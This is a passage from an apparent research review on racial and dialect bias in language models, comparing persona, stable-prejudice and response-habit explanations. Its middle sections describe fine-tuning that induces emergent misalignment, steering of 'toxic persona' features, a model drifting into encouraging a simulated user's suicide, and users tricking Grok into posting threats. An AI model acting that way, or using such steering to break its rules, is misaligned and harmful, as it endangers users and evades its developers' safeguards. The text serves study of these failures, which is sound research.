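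Johnston's objection counts heavily against the claim that Grok only echoed those around it, but less against the persona view. The published instruction mentioned political incorrectness and not Jews, but many people online who pride themselves on being politically incorrect also post antisemitic remarks. An instruction that leads the model to imitate such a person may therefore also produce antisemitism. Even so, the fact that a few lines of instruction were enough to produce it reflects the model as well as the instructions.

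Later complaints about Grok vary in their value as evidence. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records that in March 2026 X looked into racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts. IBTimes UK (2026) reports that in August 2026 users got Grok to post abuse and a violent threat by asking it to repeat text from their own profiles. The messages it describes were about Musk, not race, and the trick is closer to Tay's repetition than to anything Grok did in July 2025. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of Grok stories that Turkey's state news agency published the same month, covers events from July 2025, including the resignation of X's chief executive, so it isn't evidence of new complaints.

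### Evidence from inside models

Output alone can't show whether a model has switched characters or only changed its wording, so researchers have looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to characters, and altered the patterns they found.

The work began with the malicious-code experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure answers. They named the wider effect emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for their view, because someone who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the persona view could also have explained the model merely becoming careless. The result is stronger evidence for the persona view if the change inside the model looks like a character.

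Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a change. They first reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, measured on 44 test prompts. They turned up each one in the original model and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly.

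The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in the training text. It also responds to prompts that try to make a chatbot adopt a persona and break its rules. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed much of their misbehaviour. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the feature affects the models' behaviour. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, so "evil character" is too simple a description of what the training brought out.

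Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code was enough to remove nearly all of the misalignment, which suggests that the training that caused it had brought out a character the model already had, without erasing the usual one.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four smaller open models. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up a single feature produced malicious answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after training on bad data. Turning up one feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model prescribe how men and women should behave, which is close to this report's subject.

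They then searched a million web documents for the text that activated these features most. Much of it described villains, domination and manipulation, often on fan pages and opinion blogs. This fits the corpus view that bias comes from training data, if the model learned that bias in the form of characters. But training the models on those documents didn't reliably make them malicious. Training them on short exchanges between a user and an assistant, which another model wrote from the same material, made up to 10 per cent of their answers malicious. Apparently the villainy had to appear in the Assistant's own replies, or perhaps in a chatbot's style of prose. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

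Chen and colleagues (2025) approached the matter from the other direction, starting with a trait and looking for its direction in the model's activity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method. Researchers collect replies that show a trait and replies that don't, average the model's activity over each group and subtract:

v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

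The result, v, is a persona vector. To alter the model's conduct, they add a multiple of it to the activity h as the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and making things up. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors respond to training, system prompts and examples in the conversation. One would expect this if prompts and training can both select a character. The "evil" vector breaks down into finer features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories.

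In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions for each role. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the main ways in which the roles differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical roles such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the sober end.

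Lu and colleagues subtracted a model's average internal activity when playing other roles from its activity as the default Assistant, which gave them a direction along which they could shift the model. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it more readily took on other identities, and with a harder push it often turned mystical and theatrical. Ordinary conversation could also shift the models. They stayed in character during coding and how-to questions but drifted when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's thoughts of suicide. The researchers reduced the harm by keeping the model's activity along this direction within its normal range. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

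Together these experiments are good evidence that models have internal representations of character traits and that changing those representations changes how the models behave. None of the experiments was designed to measure racial bias. A feature that makes a model recommend crimes may also make it use slurs, since both fit the same character, but that feature may have nothing to do with the lower ratings a polite model gives a dialect.

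### A character that never leaves the stage

A character that the model plays by default works much like a disposition of the model. If the Assistant marks down applicants with certain names whenever an employer uses it, those applicants are harmed just as much if the bias belongs to a character. Shanahan and colleagues concede a similar point about chatbots that can send email or use the web, for which the distinction between acting and merely role-playing an actor "starts to look a little moot".

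One experiment suggests that the Assistant's traits also affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and asks for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued the user's words with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. If a preference can spread in this way, a prejudice might too, and it would then be misleading to say that the prejudice belonged only to the character.

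Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. At one end of the range they describe, the model itself is neutral and all its goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. At the other, the model has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might teach a model a simple rule for choosing among characters, and the rule could have effects that no character intends. For example, a model might answer speakers of one dialect as a patient teacher and speakers of another as a brisk clerk, so that users get unequal treatment even if neither character is prejudiced.

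They say the evidence doesn't settle which picture is right. Post-trained models mostly reuse features from pretraining but also have some new ones, many related to refusals and other assistant behaviour. That balance could change as companies do more post-training.

### Can the model play a bad person?

If a model can play any character, it should be able to play an unkind one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave models the profiles of real survey respondents, asked the models to answer as those people would, and compared the results with the real answers. They report 18 models in the main comparison, but their results table lists 23.

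For a question with N options, ordered from least to most benevolent, they computed

bias = Σᵢ (i/N) · Fᵢ − Σᵢ (i/N) · Gᵢ

where Fᵢ is the share of the model's answers that choose option i, and Gᵢ is the human share. Take an invented question with four options. If people choose them 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent of the time, their score is 0.725. A model that chooses them 5, 15, 40 and 40 per cent of the time scores 0.788, so its bias is about 0.06. That is roughly the average Li and colleagues found on questions about avoiding harm and about giving socially approved answers. On most other kinds of question, the average was much smaller.

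Li and colleagues then rewrote the profiles to make the respondents selfish, antisocial and tolerant of harm, and retested three models. The models became less benevolent on some questions, such as whether people are generally fair. But on helping others, avoiding harm and social approval, they never fell below the average for ordinary people. In a separate comparison of base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5, post-training raised the bias at four of five model sizes. The researchers infer that aligned models have partly lost the ability to imitate unkind people.

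This is a problem for the idea that the model is a simulator that can play anyone. It also suggests that a chatbot's good behaviour may survive an instruction to be bad, at least on multiple-choice questions that don't ask for slurs. But at least some of the missing range was still recoverable. When Li and colleagues divided the model's default preferences out of its answer probabilities, full correction pushed several categories below the human average. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues got post-trained models to play villains by turning up one feature. Post-training seems more likely to make some characters hard to reach by prompting than to remove them.

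*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares models' stated judgments of a whistle-blower's motives with what their internal activity represents. If the polite Assistant were a mask for a harsher character, the models would be expected to represent more malice internally than they expressed in their replies, but they did not. They attributed less malice to the whistle-blower than people do, both in their replies and internally. Their replies did credit him with a stronger sense of duty and more concern for others than they represented internally. The study doesn't involve race, so it can't rule out a hidden racial judgment, but it doesn't support the general suspicion that a chatbot's kindness always hides something harsher.

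### What the view predicts

If a bias against dialect speakers belongs to a character, a model should rate those speakers higher when it plays a civil rights lawyer than when it plays the Assistant, and lower when it plays a snobbish headmaster. If it marks them down by the same amount in all three roles, the character doesn't explain the bias.

If a model is playing a character, its open bigotry should also come with that character's other traits. For example, a prompt that gets the model to tell racist jokes should also make it more sexist, reckless and contemptuous of the user, because people who tell such jokes often have those traits. A model that became racist but otherwise stayed kind, careful and modest would be hard to explain as playing a familiar character.

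On this view, pushing a model back towards the Assistant should stop the slurs quickly, but it might not reduce the covert bias in the dialect ratings and could even make it worse. The Assistant resembles a well-spoken professional, and many such people in the training text are courteous to everyone but think less of those who don't talk as they do.

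## The view that the model has a stable prejudice of its own

People can sincerely profess one thing and react as though they believed another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) gives the example of Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of class the Black students never look bright to her. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student, and her grading is biased too. She may know this and be trying to change.

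Whether Juliet believes in racial equality depends on what a belief is. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to speak, judge, act and feel in ways that fit it. In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, but will also skate warily, warn others and shudder at the thought of an accident.

Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality. Schwitzgebel therefore calls hers an "in-between" case, in which it is slightly wrong to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. Similarly, a computer that crashes only after printing is neither simply stable nor simply unstable. A yes or no may still be good enough for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can call her an egalitarian, but a Black student choosing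 courses would do better to assume that she isn't one.

A chatbot could fit the same description. Nearly any current chatbot will affirm that the races are equally intelligent and defend the claim with evidence. If it also rates writers of African American English as less intelligent, matches them with worse jobs and convicts them more often in hypothetical trials, its dispositions are divided much as Juliet's are. The pattern would have to be broad, since one biased answer does not amount to a prejudice. But Juliet also feels surprise, and Schwitzgebel's cluster of dispositions includes dispositions to have experiences. If chatbots have no experiences, they can match only part of the cluster.

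### Learned prejudices

A prejudice can be learned and still belong to the person who holds it, as when a man learns contempt for his neighbours from his parents. *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), a psychology paper, notes that young children show the same implicit biases as adults, which many researchers take as a sign of early learning. A model's learned prejudice could likewise be its own, since the finished model would behave the same even if the company deleted all the training data.

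This argument removes an objection but does not show that models are prejudiced. A tape of a racist speech also got its content from people, and nobody thinks the tape is prejudiced. A prejudiced person applies the prejudice to strangers, while a tape only repeats the same words. Defenders of this view therefore need evidence that models extend what they learned to people whom no one in the training text had judged.

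### The matched-guise experiments

The best-known evidence comes from the dialect study introduced earlier, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The study adapted a technique from sociolinguistics. In a classic version, described in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, a bilingual speaker reads a text in French and in English, and listeners judge the speaker each time. Any difference in their judgments should come from the language.

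Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. They placed every text in nine sentence frames, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. For each adjective x, they computed

q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [P(x | African American English textᵢ) / P(x | standard textᵢ)]

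where n is the number of pairs. A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "lazy" is 0.020 after one tweet and 0.010 after its translation, 0.012 and 0.010 for the next pair, and 0.009 and 0.010 for the last. The log ratios are 0.69, 0.18 and −0.11, and their average is about 0.26. That makes "lazy" typically about 29 per cent more likely after the dialect. An adjective gains nothing from being a common word, because its overall frequency affects both halves of the ratio.

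The researchers also ran the test on 2,000 tweets that weren't translations of each other. This gives up some control but is more realistic, because two job applicants rarely post the same thoughts in different dialects.

The translations aren't perfect. One published example turns "finna", which means "about to", into "finally", and another replaces a reclaimed racial slur with "a guy", so a model might react to the slur and not to the grammar. To address this, Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of the dialect separately, including "ain't", the habitual "be" and the omission of "is". All eight evoked the stereotypes, some much more strongly than others. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply penalizing every departure from standard English.

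### Stereotypes from the 1930s

The experiments covered 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4 from 2023. Hofmann and colleagues compared the results with a series of surveys in which Americans chose the five adjectives that best described various ethnic groups. They also asked the models about Black people directly.

| Source | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| Survey respondents, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
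| Survey respondents, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2, race named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2, dialect only | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, dialect only | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The researchers measured agreement with the surveys by scoring how highly each model ranked the respondents' top adjectives. A perfect match scores 1, and random rankings averaged 0.16. On the dialect test, the four models they could score got between 0.32 and 0.47 against the 1933 survey, but between 0.19 and 0.23 against the 2012 survey, which isn't reliably better than chance.

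Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes about African Americans are more negative than any human stereotypes recorded in an experiment. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds because the surveys named the group and recorded what people were willing to state, while the dialect test did not mention race. A covert test of Americans in 1933 might have found more negative stereotypes than the survey did.

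### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

For employment, Hofmann and colleagues replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, meaning a typical job was about 4.5 per cent less likely after a text in African American English. The models linked the dialect least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with those such as cook, soldier and guard. Singers, musicians and comedians also ranked high, in line with an old stereotype. Among occupations with a prestige rating, those more strongly linked with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the link accounted for 19 per cent of the variation.

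In the criminal experiments, the only evidence the models received was one of the same tweets, presented as the defendant's statement. When the crime was unspecified, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. The gaps were larger for some of the newer models. In the full results, given in an earlier version of the paper by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-4 convicted 49.8 per cent of the dialect speakers and 35.3 per cent of the others.

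The researchers calculated these rates by dividing the probability of each verdict by its probability when the prompt contained no statement, then counting the verdict with the higher result. A "conviction" therefore means that the statement moved the odds towards conviction, so the rates don't show how often a model would convict anyone. The method is a sensible way to isolate the effect of dialect, and the experiment shows that dialect alone can push a model towards harsher verdicts. It doesn't predict what would happen in a trial with real evidence.

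### Larger models and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues next asked whether larger models were less prejudiced. They measured a stereotype's strength as the average score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. In the T5 family, covert strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest model to 0.113 in the largest, while overt strength fell from 0.088 to −0.091. The larger models predicted African American English better, so unfamiliarity with the dialect can't explain the increase. But in GPT-2, covert strength rose only from 0.087 to 0.089, although the largest version had about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Whether covert prejudice grows with size therefore depends heavily on the model family.

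They then compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. Raters had scored each adjective from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The average score of the adjectives that the models linked with explicit mentions of Black people rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked with the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

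The *Nature* abstract correctly states that training with human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap widened because the overt stereotypes improved, and there is no good evidence that the covert ones got worse. Comparing two commercial models also cannot fully isolate the effect of human feedback, since OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

Hofmann and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. Most people recognize open racism, so developers filter it out of the training text and annotators reject it. Few people check for dialect prejudice, and common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

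### Newer models

None of the models in the *Nature* study is still close to the best available, so its results are mainly of historical interest. The most extensive follow-up, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about matched texts in the two dialects. All 19 judged the writers less hireable when the text was in African American English, by 31 percentage points on average, and 16 also judged them less intelligent.

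The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. It is also the weakest evidence of prejudice, because the model could be applying employers' expectations without having a low opinion of the writer. That explanation fits the judgments of intelligence less well. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with only 15 pairs of sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 10 of the dialect versions and 3 of the standard ones.

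### Kind statements and harsh judgments

Defenders of this view emphasise the contrast between a model's flattering statements about Black people and its judgements of dialect speakers. The statements, as noted earlier, are hard to explain as copies of web text. Hofmann and colleagues compare the contrast to American society since the civil rights movement, in which most white people report favourable attitudes in surveys while their choices, such as where to live, sustain racial inequality. When a person's words and actions conflict, people usually treat the actions as the better guide to the person's attitude.

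Törnberg found a similar contrast in newer models. All 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, but marked down the dialect. Törnberg suggests that companies have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see.

Still, two unrelated habits could produce this contrast without a single attitude behind them. A model could learn how to answer questions about race from post-training, and what usually follows a tweet in dialect from pretraining. The researchers' wording seems to have become more cautious on this point. The earlier version of the paper says the models "have learned to hide their racism", which suggests a motive. The *Nature* version says they "obscure the racism", though it still places that racism on "a deeper level".

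In people, psychologists connect implicit attitudes with automatic mental processes and explicit ones with deliberate thought. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, point out that for language models the distinction is mainly one of method. An indirect test and a direct question get different answers, but this doesn't show that one answer reflects a deeper prejudice than the other.

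The contrast also doesn't appear everywhere. GPT-2's associations were mostly negative even when the prompt named Black people. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often increased the bias against it, and *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports the same for German. Hofmann and colleagues named a race rather than a dialect, so these dialect results don't directly contradict theirs. Developers may have taught models to speak well of Black people without teaching them to speak well of people who use African American English or Bavarian.

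### Belief, feeling and endorsement

Some philosophers would say that even Juliet has no racist belief. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler reserve "belief" for the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the automatic part "alief", so on her view Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. The Brains Blog's *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* adds that a belief must combine freely with other beliefs to yield new conclusions, which implicit attitudes do only inconsistently. *Am I A Racist?* argues that people like Juliet don't count as racist on any of the accounts it considers, which define racism by belief, behaviour or feeling.

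Schwitzgebel replies that the two parts of the mind are much less sharply divided than this. Automatic responses often follow evidence, as when someone who has started parking in a new place soon walks there without thinking. Sincere declarations are often less responsive, and Juliet's belief in equality, for example, probably owes a lot to her politics and would be slow to change if the evidence did. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* also rejects the idea that people whose conduct conflicts with their words simply believe what they say.

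Giving priority to a chatbot's declarations is even harder to justify, because the same parameters produce both the statement about equality and the low rating. Post-training rewarded the statement whether or not it affected the rating. A chatbot that reasons at length before it answers might be more like a person who reflects, but only if its reasoning changed the rating.

The reply is weaker against those who think that prejudice requires dislike. Nobody has shown that a chatbot dislikes anyone, so on their definition the evidence can show at most a disposition, not a prejudice.

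### Persons or situations

Another objection comes from research on human bias. Tests of implicit bias give steady averages for large groups, but an individual's score can change a lot within weeks. *The Bias of Crowds*, by the psychologists Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, explains this by treating implicit bias as a feature of situations more than of people. Surroundings temporarily bring certain associations to mind, so each person's score fluctuates, but the average reflects the place, much as the average of many poor guesses can be accurate. In an example from the National Academies' *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, areas where a larger share of people were enslaved in 1860 tend to have higher average implicit bias today, with a correlation of 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states.

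If human prejudice comes partly from situations, it seems odd to say that a chatbot has a prejudice of its own. Its situation is the prompt, and a huge number of people wrote its training text.

Connor and Evers (2020) offer a simpler explanation in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, arguing that individuals do have lasting biases but the tests measure them badly. Averaging over many people cancels the errors, so group scores look stable when individual scores don't. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) reply with a paper titled *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*.

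The same ambiguity affects tests of chatbots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the log ratio for "lazy" averages 0.1 across pairs of tweets, with a standard deviation of 1. The word would be more likely after the dialect version in only about 54 per cent of pairs. But the average over 2,019 pairs would have a standard error of 0.022, so the bias would be clear. One could describe the model as having a slight but steady bias, or as having no settled view and reacting to each tweet.

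Researchers can separate these descriptions more easily for a model than for a person, because a person changes between tests while a model's parameters can stay fixed. When the parameters are fixed, any instability must come from the prompt or from chance in the sampling. Hofmann and colleagues found that the adjective scores under their nine sentence frames were highly correlated, which favours a stable prejudice. The choice of tweets affected the scores more. Scores from the translated pairs and from the unrelated tweets correlated at 0.70 to 0.83 for the three older models, but at only 0.19 for GPT-3.5. The researchers attribute this to adjectives such as "musical", which GPT-3.5 linked with the dialect only in the translated pairs.

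### One model, many characters

The persona view holds that a low rating shows only how one character judges people. Someone who thinks the model has a stable prejudice can reply that the bias also appeared in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which were never post-trained as assistants, so the bias can't belong to the Assistant alone. The persona theorist can answer that those models were imitating an ordinary web writer.

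People also behave differently in different settings, and Schwitzgebel discusses a view on which Juliet's belief changes with the setting. In Darrell Rowbottom's version, she believes in equality during a debate and loses confidence in it in the classroom. Schwitzgebel objects that this view can't describe her general attitude, for instance while she is mowing the lawn. A model might likewise have a general attitude, consisting of whatever its characters have in common, such as a low opinion of one dialect.

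### How the view could turn out false

A stable prejudice should persist across settings and characters, even when an instruction forbids it. It should also extend to tasks unlike anything in the training text. For instance, a model prejudiced against dialect speakers should seat them further from the bride than other guests when asked to plan the seating at a wedding.

The different signs of a prejudice should also go together, so a model with strong stereotypes should make harsher decisions than a model with weak ones. The results in the earlier version of the *Nature* paper allow a rough check of this on three models.

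| Model | Covert stereotype strength | Extra convictions (percentage points) | Extra death sentences (percentage points) | Variation in job prestige explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 29% |
| RoBERTa | 0.12 to 0.17 | 11.8 | 3.4 | 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.19 | 18.0 | 10.8 | 2% |

The convictions rise with the strength of the stereotype, as the view predicts. The death sentences show no consistent trend, and the job results run opposite to the prediction. For GPT-3.5, the link between dialect and low-prestige work was too weak to distinguish from chance, partly because the model so often matched dialect speakers with jobs in music and entertainment. Three models are too few to settle the question, but the results look more like several loosely related biases than one prejudice.

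Retraining offers a better test. If a single disposition produces the low ratings, the poor jobs and the harsh verdicts, then training a model to rate both dialects equally should also improve its choice of jobs and its verdicts. Kondapally and colleagues retrained on the ratings alone and got mixed results, which fit a single disposition poorly. If researchers have to remove the prejudice one adjective at a time, it may be better described as a collection of habits.

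## The view that the tests measure response habits, not attitudes

Whether a model has one prejudice or a collection of biased habits matters only if the tests measure how it treats groups of people. Some may instead measure response habits triggered by a question's format, such as agreeing with any statement or picking the first option.

A test is reliable if repeating it gives similar scores, and valid if the scores reflect what the tester wants to measure. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, illustrates the difference with a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It reads the top of its scale every time, so its readings are reliable but don't show how hot the water is. A chatbot's steady score on a human questionnaire may be just as uninformative. In one experiment Lin describes, relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models'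 apparent moral preferences.

Racial bias tests can have the same problem. In *Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots*, Benosman (2025) adapted a racism questionnaire for chatbots, added two association tests, and gave all three to GPT-4o under 500 invented personalities. When Benosman repeated the tests, the correlations between the first and second scores were 0.86 for the questionnaire and almost exactly 1 for the other two. But the correlations between different tests were below 0.25. If all three measured the same racial bias, personalities with high scores on one should have had high scores on the others. The result is preliminary, comes from a single model, and doesn't show which test is at fault.

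### Separating a trait from a habit

Meyer and colleagues used a technique from human psychology to measure the problem. A questionnaire about neuroticism, the tendency to worry, might include the forward-worded item "I worry about things" and the reverse-worded item "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

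They describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is random noise. The sign k_j is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. A strong trait raises the answers to forward-worded items and lowers the answers to reverse-worded ones, while a positive response bias raises both.

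If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward-worded items and R the average answer to the reverse-worded ones, the two parts can be estimated as

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose two models take a test of prejudice against islanders, rating each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The test has forward-worded items, such as "Islanders are lazy", and reverse-worded items, such as "Islanders work hard".

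| | F | R | Trait | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | +1.1 |
| Model B | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.9 | −0.3 |

Model A agrees with nearly everything, including praise of islanders, while Model B's answers show a clearly hostile pattern. But on a questionnaire with only forward-worded items, Model A would look more prejudiced than Model B.

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 post-trained models, 46 open and 10 commercial. They used 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five covered personality and 24 covered risk-taking, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people on the personality instruments and 1,507 people on the risk-taking instruments.

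On neuroticism, the correlation between F and R was −0.82 across people, as expected if a real trait drove the answers, but +0.68 across models. The share of variation due to response bias is (1 + correlation) / 2, which gives 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five personality traits, response bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 per cent between models. Five models each answered every personality item with the same number.

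The bias also made poor tests look reliable. Psychologists often judge a test by Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the answers to its items rise and fall together. On tests with few or no reverse-worded items, the models' alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96, a range that would normally count as excellent. On balanced tests it fell sharply, and on one task it dropped to −0.52.

Better models had less of this bias, but still had some. In a comparison across 14 instruments, the commercial models' average response bias was about half that of the open models and more than twice that of the average person. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, doesn't easily explain the bias, because some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing.

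These percentages describe differences between models. If every model were equally hostile to islanders, the hostility would add nothing to the differences, and response bias could account for all of them. That probably didn't happen with personality, since the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, but it could easily happen with racism, because companies train nearly all chatbots to reject it.

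### What carries over to tests of prejudice

Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk, so their percentages don't apply to racial bias. But racism questionnaires use much the same format. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models one of them, along with questionnaires about sexism and morality. When items were rephrased, most models answered about as consistently as 150 Americans did. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should have made no difference, reduced consistency more. Llama 3.1 8B then kept only 28 per cent of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19 per cent on the sexism scale.

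The dialect experiments are much less exposed to this problem. Hofmann and colleagues used ratios that cancel out a general habit of favouring one adjective. Törnberg's yes-or-no questions are similarly protected, because a model that tends to answer yes should do so for both dialects. A tester who shows two texts side by side has to swap their order, or a preference for the first text could be mistaken for a preference for standard English.

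### Changing the format of a survey

Response bias is only one way a test's design can shape its result. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys of the cultural values of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested whether a model's answers stay the same when only the presentation changes, whether its views on a few issues predict its views on others, and whether a prompt can get it to answer as people from a given country would.

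Researchers tested the models' stability with 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an answer's full text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

They also ran a hiring exercise with pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. This is weaker evidence of unreliability than the effect of reordering answers, since a sensible person might also change an opinion after thinking, or see a letter differently as an applicant.

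Khan and colleagues also found that they could not reliably extrapolate from a few cultural dimensions to the full set. When they grouped countries by one or two dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so the result points to a problem with short surveys more than with models.

Steering, in which a prompt told the models which country's people to imitate, produced the largest errors. The models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. Automatically improving the prompt reduced this to about twice as far. If a model can't convincingly imitate an ordinary Brazilian or Jordanian survey respondent, a test that relies on such imitations may reveal little about how a prejudiced person of that nationality would behave.

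### Unequal lives and forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite, that large models have coherent values and do more than repeat the biases in their training data. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time. This habit would look like indifference and couldn't produce a ranking.

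They gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x, a number for how much the model favours it, and a variance σ_x², which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If these numbers predict a model's choices well, a single ranking explains most of them. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples contained a contradiction, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

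Mazeika and colleagues then had models compare different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, and worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, roughly ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States.

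Even a slight preference for one country can produce the ten-to-one figure if the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2 for both countries and every variance is 1. An exchange rate of ten to one then means a utility gap of 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, between equal numbers of lives in the two countries. With that gap, the model would choose the Japanese lives about 63 per cent of the time.

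Khan and colleagues suspected that the ranking depended on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. When they removed that option, some countries again ranked above others. They tested only one model and averaged its ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they did not exactly repeat the original experiment.

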